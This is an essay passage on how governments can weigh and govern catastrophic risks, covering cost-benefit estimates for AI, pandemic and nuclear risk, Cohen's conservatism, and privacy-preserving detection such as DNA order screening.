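Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this ordinary method already justifies spending far more on catastrophic risk than governments do now. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of catastrophe. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. Since at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years,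 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The nuclear part of this is probably too high because it assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Shulman himself expects fewer famine deaths than the cited estimate, though still billions.

Their package includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The parts add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to "less than $400 billion". Almost none of it would involve watching individuals or restricting what they do, so people would mainly give up money.

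They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they discount it at 7 percent a year:

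$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

So the package passes even on assumptions they chose to make passing hard. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. With their best guess of a 0.5-point cut, the benefits are more than five times the costs.

The case for the package depends on the estimate that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but it's a judgement, and on their most cautious assumptions the package would not be worth its cost if the true figure were below about 0.06 points.

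They also make an argument that relies less on guesswork. One estimate puts the total loss to the United States from Covid-19 at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1 percent. Cutting it by a fifth, to 0.8 percent, would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year, so their benefits would slightly exceed their cost even without counting the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

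### Why not count everyone who might ever live?

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this premise, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by living people for a minuscule reduction in risk. For example, a government could cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies, whose residents would live permanently sealed off so that they could rebuild the world after a disaster. Voters would throw such a government out, and Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to imposing such policies against voters' will.

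They also expect the extra sacrifice to achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Making research safer so that the first probability halves would lower the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the second probability, the same safety measures would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

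Some measures would do a lot for the distant future but very little for people alive now, the main example being a refuge that shelters a few thousand survivors. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on these measures on how much citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but would commit not to push the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

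This is a good answer to the worry that people who care about the far future will sacrifice everyone else to it. The claim that little would be lost is less convincing, because a ten-year package provides ten years of protection, and safeguards that lapse do little for humanity's chances over a thousand years.

### When people would pay with their privacy

Cost-benefit analysis can in principle also handle safeguards that take away liberty or privacy. In an example with invented numbers, a monitoring system cuts each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points over ten years in a country of 330 million people. It saves 330,000 lives on average, which are worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

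If each person would need $2,000 a year to accept the monitoring willingly, the loss over ten years is 330 million × $2,000 × 10 = $6.6 trillion, twice the benefit, so the system fails. If each person would need only $100 a year, the loss is $330 billion and the system passes easily. The break-even point is $1,000 a year. Bostrom's $140 for equipment is small compared with the difference between $100 and $2,000, so the decision depends mostly on how much people mind being watched.

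The design of a system can therefore matter as much as its effectiveness. If better privacy protection lowered the amount people would need to accept the system from $2,000 to $800 a year, a system that had failed the cost-benefit test would pass it, even counting the cost of equipment. But the system might also make a permanent dictatorship more likely. If it raised that chance by 0.05 percentage points, and people thought living under a dictatorship was as bad as dying, half the benefit would disappear and the break-even point would fall to $500.

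### How much risk is growth worth?

Safeguards can also cost people the benefits of a technology. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), is a model of that choice. Suppose AI raises everybody's consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. One more year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and the average person consumes about $40,000. Since 0.01 × 6 is less than 0.10, people should start using the AI. As they get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them. When v reaches 10, they should stop.

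How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, often measured by γ, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 1 in 3.

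When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. Then v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, whichever curve is right, because 0.02 × 6 is 0.12, which is more than 0.10.

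Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking for various benefits:

| What AI provides if people survive | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, wellbeing in the model is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Without any other source of growth, nobody should risk more than a 1 in 7 chance of death to go from 6 to 7. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit is 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent.

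Longer lives change the answer much more than greater wealth does, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. A ban on a dangerous technology therefore looks worse if the technology would also cure diseases. However, Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than that because no one would be left to recover. Jones acknowledges that they would accept less risk.

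### How much should people pay to make AI safer?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he grants there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

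Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions at random over 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

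These figures look too high on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which overvalues lives tenfold. With that corrected, even the first dollar spent in the baseline case would return less than 50 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

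Heavy spending could still be right if the danger is greater. With the same correction, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites produced median risk estimates of 10 and 5 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would cut the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of at least 0.055 points from $400 billion, about 15 times as much per dollar. The difference may be partly because they cover more dangers than AI, and because the first measures a government pays for should be the most effective. But nobody has measured either figure, and the gap is large enough to determine whether a big programme is worth the money.

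### When the worst cases take over the calculation

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about extreme outcomes could make the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite. In that case, standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything now to make the future a little safer.

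To see how, imagine a series of possible disasters that would leave people with half of today's consumption, a quarter, an eighth and so on. When γ is 2, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to the survivors. If each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 times as much as the one before to the expected value of an extra dollar, and the total is finite. If each is half as likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. A probability distribution has a fat tail, in Weitzman's sense, if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink more slowly than exponentially. Each further halving then eventually becomes almost as likely as the last, so the total is infinite for any constant γ above zero.

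Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when experience is limited. Suppose the true distribution is a normal bell curve, which has thin tails, but researchers have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. They can't rule out that the curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a curve with fat tails. More data makes the tails less important, but no finite amount gets rid of them.

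His example was climate change. Using 22 studies and allowing for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from warming soils, he estimated about a 5 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C, and about a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they predate the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's narrower range.

Weitzman put a limit on the possible loss from climate change, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. This makes the total finite, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. But the total depends heavily on the value placed on civilisation, which nobody has observed.

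In his reply, the economist William Nordhaus emphasises that the result is infinite only when fat tails are combined with strong aversion to risk. These conditions matter because the infinity comes from applying the formula to people who have almost nothing, where nobody has tested it. In Jones's version with γ = 2, living on a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, is no better than being dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living.

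An infinite value would also be useless for setting a budget, because asteroids, pathogens and AI could all have fat tails and a government cannot spend everything on each of them. Weitzman's more useful point is that an analyst who leaves out extreme outcomes because their probabilities are uncertain may leave out most of what matters.

### Preparing for the worst case

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, a regulator could use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule this would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the rule for most regulation but defends it when the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to that outcome, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much.

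The last condition brings back part of the problem, because a regulator who has no idea how likely a disaster is will find it hard to say how much is too much to give up. The rule is therefore most useful for cheap precautions, such as food reserves, where the exact probability hardly matters.

Sunstein has also criticised the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to act against a possible danger until somebody proves it safe. He objects that precautions create dangers too, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, the worst outcome might be the devastation of civilisation without surveillance against engineered pathogens, and a permanent worldwide tyranny with it. Regulators can't apply maximin until somebody decides which of those is worse.

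Slowing technology could also be dangerous. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", when societies are advanced enough to endanger themselves but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. They suggest it may be best to grow faster and get through this period sooner, much as Tabarrok wants to speed up invention to shorten the wait for an antidote. But slower growth might also make each year safer. If it doubled the length of the dangerous period, it would have to halve the annual risk to keep the total risk about the same. Whether it would depends on which technologies slow down.

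### What prices can't settle

In the monitoring example, everyone would accept monitoring for some sum of money. But someone who thinks the government has no right to film them at home might refuse any sum, and a single refusal would make the total cost infinite. Analysts can avoid this by asking how much people would pay to stop the monitoring, since nobody can pay more than they have. That question assumes the government is entitled to watch people unless they pay it to stop, so analysts have to decide who holds the right before they calculate the cost.

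Shulman and Thornley would include moral commitments by measuring what citizens will pay to uphold them. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice estimated how much Americans would pay to prevent rape and used the figure to justify a rule against rape in prisons. But prisoners would have had the same claim to protection even if the public had been willing to pay nothing.

Adding up the totals also hides who bears the burden. Suppose that nine people in ten would accept monitoring for $100 a year, while the tenth belongs to a group that the police already treat badly and would need $4,000. The average is $490, well below the break-even point of $1,000, so the system passes. Everyone gets protection worth $1,000 a year, but people in the minority each lose $3,000 a year overall unless somebody compensates them, which the calculation doesn't require. Gambling on growth raises a similar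 problem. In Jones's model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, because extra consumption would improve their lives more, but everyone faces the same risk of extinction.

No one can check the probabilities afterwards, either. On the most cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but not if it cuts it by 0.05. In both cases, and even if the package did nothing, the most likely result would be a decade without a catastrophe. This matters less for vaccines and wastewater monitoring, because if they turn out to be a poor investment, a government has wasted some money and can stop. It matters more for a surveillance system, because the loss of privacy is certain, the benefit is a guess, and the people in charge may not agree to switch it off.

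## How can institutions protect what cannot be replaced?

Cost-benefit analysis treats a loss as compensated if something worth more replaces it. This works for a lorry or a sack of rice, but less well for a language or a species, because people who care about one usually want that particular one, and nobody can bring it back once it is gone.

The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen thought these people were right. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Michael Otsuka explains in his *Editor's Preface* to Cohen's essays that a proposal for Cohen's Oxford college, All Souls, to take outside money prompted him to write the argument down.

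### Cohen's reason for keeping what exists

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, use Michelangelo's David to illustrate Cohen's idea of particular value. Suppose the statue were made of a material so rare that Michelangelo could make an even more beautiful Eve only by destroying the David. Someone who would agree to this values the David only for its beauty. Cohen thought we should also value it as the particular thing it is. He separately described personal value, which a thing has because of its connection to somebody, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it. He also thought we should accept some things as given instead of always trying to improve them.

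Other reasons can outweigh the bias. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the essays, writes the condition for replacing x with y as

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y are the values of the two things and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for already existing. If the David is worth 100 and its extra weight is 10, an Eve worth 108 is not good enough to justify the exchange, but an Eve worth 115 is. Even then, Cohen thought, people should regret losing the David.

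Cohen never said how large the extra weight should be, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer. But a planning office needs an answer to decide whether to approve a demolition.

The argument works well for a language. Suppose a government could persuade the 5,000 speakers of a small language to raise their children in a neighbouring one with more books and jobs. The children might communicate better, but a particular language with its own poems and jokes would disappear, and its speakers would lose something they had a personal connection to. That loss is a good reason to pay for schools and dictionaries, but a much weaker reason to force parents to use the language, because much of its value depends on what it means to them.

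A species can also be irreplaceable, although its individual animals die and only the lineage survives. Even if engineers could replace a rare parrot species with a hardier and slightly prettier one, there would still be a reason to keep the original. That reason is much weaker for the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

Cohen's argument is least convincing for a free press. People value a free press largely because it does things like exposing corruption, though an old newspaper may also have particular value. If another arrangement did this work better, the argument would give people only a modest reason to refuse it. They have a stronger reason to be wary, because officials who offered a replacement would benefit from weaker scrutiny. And if the replacement failed, the reporters and readers who made the old press work might be gone.

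### Is this just a preference for the status quo?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect irrational attachment to the status quo. As the EA Forum explains it, if someone thinks changing something in one direction would be bad, we should ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is best. For example, the world has about 7,000 languages. Someone who thinks 6,000 would be worse and 8,000 no better needs to explain why 7,000 is best.

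Cohen replied that the test is about which consequences are best, whereas his view is about how to treat valuable things. He could say that there is nothing special about having 7,000 languages. Going down to 6,000 would destroy a thousand existing languages, while declining to invent another thousand would destroy none. He also wanted to keep only what is valuable. Injustice has no value, so his conservatism did not support keeping an unjust law merely because it was old.

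This answers the reversal test, but Bader found a different problem. A replacement also gains extra weight once it exists. Suppose somebody wrongly destroys the David and makes the Eve, which is worth 108. The statue worth 115 would have been good enough to replace the David, but it is only 7 better than the Eve, so the bias now protects the Eve from being replaced. A planning law that worked this way would reward a developer who knocked down an old theatre overnight, because the car park built in its place would then get the extra weight.

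*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) avoids this by basing the bias on people's attachments. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and the attachment fades slowly after those things are destroyed, so they have a reason to restore what they recently lost. The weakness of this account is that it doesn't cover undiscovered species, because nobody is attached to them.

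Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases can be explained without a special bias if a thing's history is part of its value. The David has five centuries of history that a new Eve would lack. Pugh and colleagues observe that people would be much less reluctant to destroy a newly made Eve for something better. Backups are also limited for this reason, since even a perfect copy of the David would not have its history.

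### The value of waiting

So far the examples have assumed that people know what a thing is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines what to do when people don't know this and can't undo their choice.

Suppose developing a site now yields 15. The intact site is worth 30 with probability 0.4, perhaps because a plant there contains a useful drug, and otherwise nothing. If the owner has to decide today once and for all, she should develop, because the intact site is worth only 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average. But if she can find out first, she can keep the site when it is worth 30 and develop it when it isn't. Her average return is then

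0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 15 = 21

That is 6 more than developing now, so she should wait if the delay costs her less than 6. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. If she could restore a bulldozed site at no cost, she could develop at once and change her mind later. If nobody investigates the site, she learns nothing by waiting, and 15 is still more than 12.

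Waiting is worth less when the investigation is less reliable. If a survey gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whatever the truth is, the average return from waiting falls from 21 to 18. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, waiting gains her nothing, because even after a favourable survey the intact site would be worth only 15 on average, the same as developing it.

Option value and Cohen's argument give different reasons to keep the site. If the survey shows that the intact site is worth 14, the owner has nothing left to learn and, by the option-value reasoning, should develop it, which is worth 15, but Cohen would still see some reason to keep it.

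Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a government delays a vaccine factory for ten years to study its effect on a wetland, a pandemic might arrive in the fourth year. Adopting a safeguard that is hard to dismantle, such as Bostrom's system of monitoring everybody, can do irreversible harm too. A trial in one city with a fixed end date would let people learn about the safeguard before committing to it, though they would have less protection in the meantime.

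### Four ways to protect something

A decision to keep something is only useful if it outlasts the government that made it. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who may act | Who pays | If a government defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard seed vault | The gene bank that deposited the seeds | Mainly Norway and an international crop fund | A copy survives abroad, unless Norway is the one that defects |
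| Antarctic Treaty | Member states, which decide by consensus and can inspect each other's stations | Each state, for its own stations | Other states can expose it and protest |
| World Heritage and the 1954 Hague Convention | Mostly the state that has the site | Mostly that state | The site may lose its listing, and individuals may face trial |
| Whanganui River Act | Two guardians | The New Zealand government | The guardians can go to court, but Parliament can change the law |

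The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on an Arctic archipelago, stores duplicates from gene banks around the world. Norway set it up with the Crop Trust, an international fund for crop diversity, and NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank. The war in Syria was the vault's first real test. ICARDA, a research centre, had kept about 141,000 seed samples near Aleppo. Common Dreams (2015) described the collection as globally important and mostly unique. According to ICARDA, the seeds in Aleppo were still safely stored, but staff could no longer regrow them or send them to plant breeders.

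Before the war, staff had duplicated much of the collection elsewhere, and 83 percent of it reached Svalbard, according to the Crop Trust. In September 2015, ICARDA made the vault's first withdrawal, about 38,000 samples, which went to Lebanon and Morocco for planting (Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food, 2015, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank*). It withdrew another 54,354 samples in 2017 (Svalbard Global Seed Vault, *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*). By the time of a later withdrawal, ICARDA had returned 42,729 newly grown samples to the vault. The Crop Trust contributed a little over $75,000 to the 2015 and 2017 shipments, which is very little for rebuilding a collection of this size.

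The vault worked because staff made the copies before they needed them and had somewhere safe to plant them. But frozen seeds slowly die, so somebody has to keep growing new ones, and seeds don't adapt to new pests while frozen. Copies are also less useful for other things people value. Recordings can help someone learn a language, but they can't replace a community that speaks it.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They set aside their disputes over who owned the continent, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and gave each other the right to inspect any station. A 1991 protocol added a ban on mining, and from 2048 any state with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol. These rules have held so far, but mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive, so governments have had little reason to break them. The treaty's success is therefore weaker evidence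 than it seems that similar rules could protect places people badly want to exploit.

Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, a government nominates a site in its own territory and a committee of 21 states decides whether to list it. The government keeps control of the site. In 2005 voters in Dresden approved a new bridge across the Elbe valley, which was on the list. The committee objected, but the city went ahead with it, and in 2009 the committee removed the valley from the list, the strongest sanction it had.

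The 1954 Hague Convention requires states to protect cultural property in war and not to attack it, with an exception for military necessity. It relies on armies to obey and courts to punish violations afterwards. When armed groups destroyed mausoleums in Timbuktu in 2012, the International Criminal Court prosecuted one of the men responsible under its own statute and sentenced him in 2016 to nine years in prison. Local masons had already rebuilt the mausoleums, which may have restored much of their personal value to the people who pray there, but the original walls are gone.

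**Legal guardians.** New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The Crown nominates one, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. The office speaks for the river rather than for either side, the Whanganui Chronicle reported. The settlement included NZ$80 million in financial redress. It also included NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework, according to the NZ Herald.

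The guardians can speak for the river in court, but the Act left existing private property rights and rights to water in place. Parliament could also repeal the Act by an ordinary majority. The Act's best protection may be the Whanganui iwi, who pressed their claims to the river for more than a century and would fight a repeal. The Act was also meant to record an apology and settle those claims, so cleaner water would be only one measure of its success.

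### Do protected areas work?

It is hard to tell whether parks and reserves protect nature, because governments often put them where few people wanted to farm or build anyway. *Methodology to identify ecologically matching areas and its applications in conservation planning* explains that researchers therefore need to compare each protected area with unprotected land that has similar terrain, farming potential and other conditions.

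*A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas* (Geldmann, Manica and colleagues, 2019) compared 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries with matched unprotected land. It measured human pressure by changes in population density, night-time lighting and cropland between 1995 and 2010. On average, protection had not reduced the growth in human pressure. Pressure grew more slowly in protected areas than on matched land in North America, Australasia and the region that includes Europe and northern Asia, but faster in sub-Saharan Africa, tropical Asia and Latin America.

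Forests were an exception. Protected forests in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra did better than similar unprotected forests. Earlier studies had relied mostly on satellite images of forests, so they may have overstated how well protection works outside forests.

Geldmann and colleagues could not test why so many areas did badly, but they suggest that creating a park can weaken the land rights of the people who live there. Those people may have been keeping loggers and farmers out, and an underfunded park service may not be able to replace them. The index also leaves out the threats from hunting, invasive species and climate change.

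Newer work is a little more encouraging. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* (2026) used matched comparisons and found that strict protection reduced forest cover loss by 25 percent, though the margin of error extended almost to zero. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (2026) found far less human pressure in protected areas than on unprotected land, but this doesn't show that protection was the cause, since pressure may have been low there from the start. *Mixed effects of a national protected area network* notes that few studies measure wildlife directly, so the loss of many animals could go undetected in areas that keep their trees.

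### Refuges for people

Refuges belong to the resilience layer of defence against extinction. They are among the few safeguards that would restrict only the people who volunteered to live in them.

Isolation can protect a population from disease. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa quarantined ships and had no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland land sick passengers, and about a fifth of the territory's people died. But isolation is hard to maintain when a place depends on outside supplies. In December 2020, Covid-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica and infected 36 people.

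People might not notice an engineered virus until it had spread everywhere, so a refuge against one would need to keep some residents isolated at all times, perhaps in shifts, with a quarantine before each new group entered. It would also need enough food to outlast the danger, and enough people and skills to start again. The Svalbard seed vault would be of little use to survivors who couldn't reach it or didn't know how to farm.

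A refuge could save humanity without preserving most of what people value. The world has 7,000 languages, so a refuge with 5,000 residents couldn't include a native speaker of each. Somebody would also have to choose the residents. If political leaders reserved the places for themselves and their families, they would have less to fear from a nuclear war than everyone else.

### Whose goods, and for how long?

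Governments and experts tend to protect what they already know and admire. Nearly half of all World Heritage sites are in Europe and North America and fewer than a tenth are in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because governments must nominate their own sites, which takes money and expertise. Cohen's essay had a similar problem. Colleagues persuaded him to cut the references to All Souls from one version because critics might mock the argument as an elite college's defence of itself, and Otsuka restored them after his death.

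Protecting something can also deprive people of what they value. A herder whose pasture becomes a park she cannot use may lose her income and a way of life that Cohen's argument would give us reason to keep. The Ethiopian study measured local people's food, diet and material wellbeing as well as forest cover, which is a sensible way to judge a reserve. The Whanganui settlement went further and gave the people most attached to the river a permanent say in who represents it.

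Protecting people's ability to continue a practice is safer than requiring the practice to stay the same. A language survives by changing, so a law that forbade new words would harm it. Schools and broadcasts keep it available to children, who can then decide how to use it. When a choice is hard to reverse, a delay lets people learn more without giving the present generation a permanent veto. To amend Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, parliament has to pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. This gives voters a chance to stop a government that wants to weaken the press, but they also have to wait through an election to correct a mistake in the Act.

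## Can dangerous acts be detected without watching everyone?

A system that watched everyone for signs of planned mass murder would mostly flag innocent people because plotters are so rare, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose a detector spots all 8,000 of Bostrom's would-be destroyers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the world's other eight billion people. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. That is ten times as many as Bostrom expects a frightened public to lock up.

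To flag only one innocent person per plotter, the detector could be wrong about only one innocent person in a million. Nobody can judge intentions from behaviour nearly that accurately. A second test with the same 0.1 percent error rate would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 8 million to 8,000, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. The two tests would probably share many errors. For example, both would likely flag a virologist who reads about smallpox and buys laboratory equipment.

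### What bulk surveillance has achieved

The best-documented test of bulk surveillance is the US National Security Agency's collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in June 2013. The agency gathered records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could trace a suspicious number's contacts up to three steps away. If each person had 75 contacts, three steps would reach more than 420,000 people.

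In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified files, reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme, partly because they thought the programme was also useful for quickly ruling out suspected connections.

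Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the agency requested specific ones. The board later reported that the new programme had cost about $100 million by 2019 and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

In July 2014 the board was much more positive about a different programme, which collected the communications of chosen foreigners abroad, about 90,000 in 2013. The board counted around thirty cases in which this surveillance had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The comparison is imperfect because the second programme collected what people said and not just whom they called. It also picked up Americans' conversations with the targets, without individual warrants. But the result fits the arithmetic, since the agency started with people it already had some reason to suspect.

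Surveillance can also change what innocent people do. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured it. He found no comparable fall for other groups of articles, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is an unlikely explanation.

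Penney had monthly totals rather than records of individual readers, so he couldn't tell who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism might have faded for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that people may avoid lawful reading even if nobody misuses the data, and a privacy law that only punished misuse would not fix that.

### Watching a chokepoint

The authorities would flag fewer innocent people for each plotter if they watched a chokepoint instead of a whole population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800,000 people buy a specialised laboratory product, and that 80 of the 8,000 plotters have the skill to use it and need to buy it. The same detector would flag about 800 innocent buyers, or 10 for each plotter instead of 1,000. It would also leave 99.99 percent of the world's people unmonitored.

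Monitoring a chokepoint may also make detection more accurate. People have many innocent reasons to be interested in viruses but few to order the genes of a dangerous one, and most of those few are easy to check because a laboratory working with the virus should already have permission.

This only works if plotters can't get what they need another way. The organizations being checked will also have secrets to protect. A drug company doesn't want outsiders to read its DNA orders, and a government doesn't want foreign inspectors to learn how its warheads work.

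### Learning one fact and nothing else

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) discuss how to let people use information for an agreed purpose and nothing else. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what is in it. By contrast, a customer who uses a driving licence to prove that she is over 18 also has to show her name and address.

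Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, where someone who receives information can usually do what they like with it. One solution is to appoint an overseer, but the overseer then sees everything and might misuse it too, so somebody has to watch the overseer. They call this the recursive oversight problem.

They divide structured transparency into five components and illustrate each with a letter.

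| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out more from the result than they should | The writer leaves out sensitive details |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The signature |
| Output verification | Nobody tampered with the processing | The wax seal |
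| Flow governance | Only the agreed people control how the information is used | A safe that only the recipient can open |

Paper-based systems often have to give up some privacy to allow verification. A tax auditor, for example, has to read a company's accounts to check them. With modern cryptography, an auditor could run agreed tests on encrypted accounts and see only the results.

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

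Biologists order custom DNA from specialist companies or print it on benchtop machines in their own laboratories. In 2002 it cost over $10 per base pair, the unit of DNA's length, and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Many companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but an order may be a trade secret and a list could help someone choose a weapon, so both must be kept confidential.

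*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system meant to protect both customers' orders and the list of dangerous sequences. The DNA synthesis company's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number with a hash, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The database holds hashes of dangerous pieces, so the system can look for matches without access to the DNA sequences.

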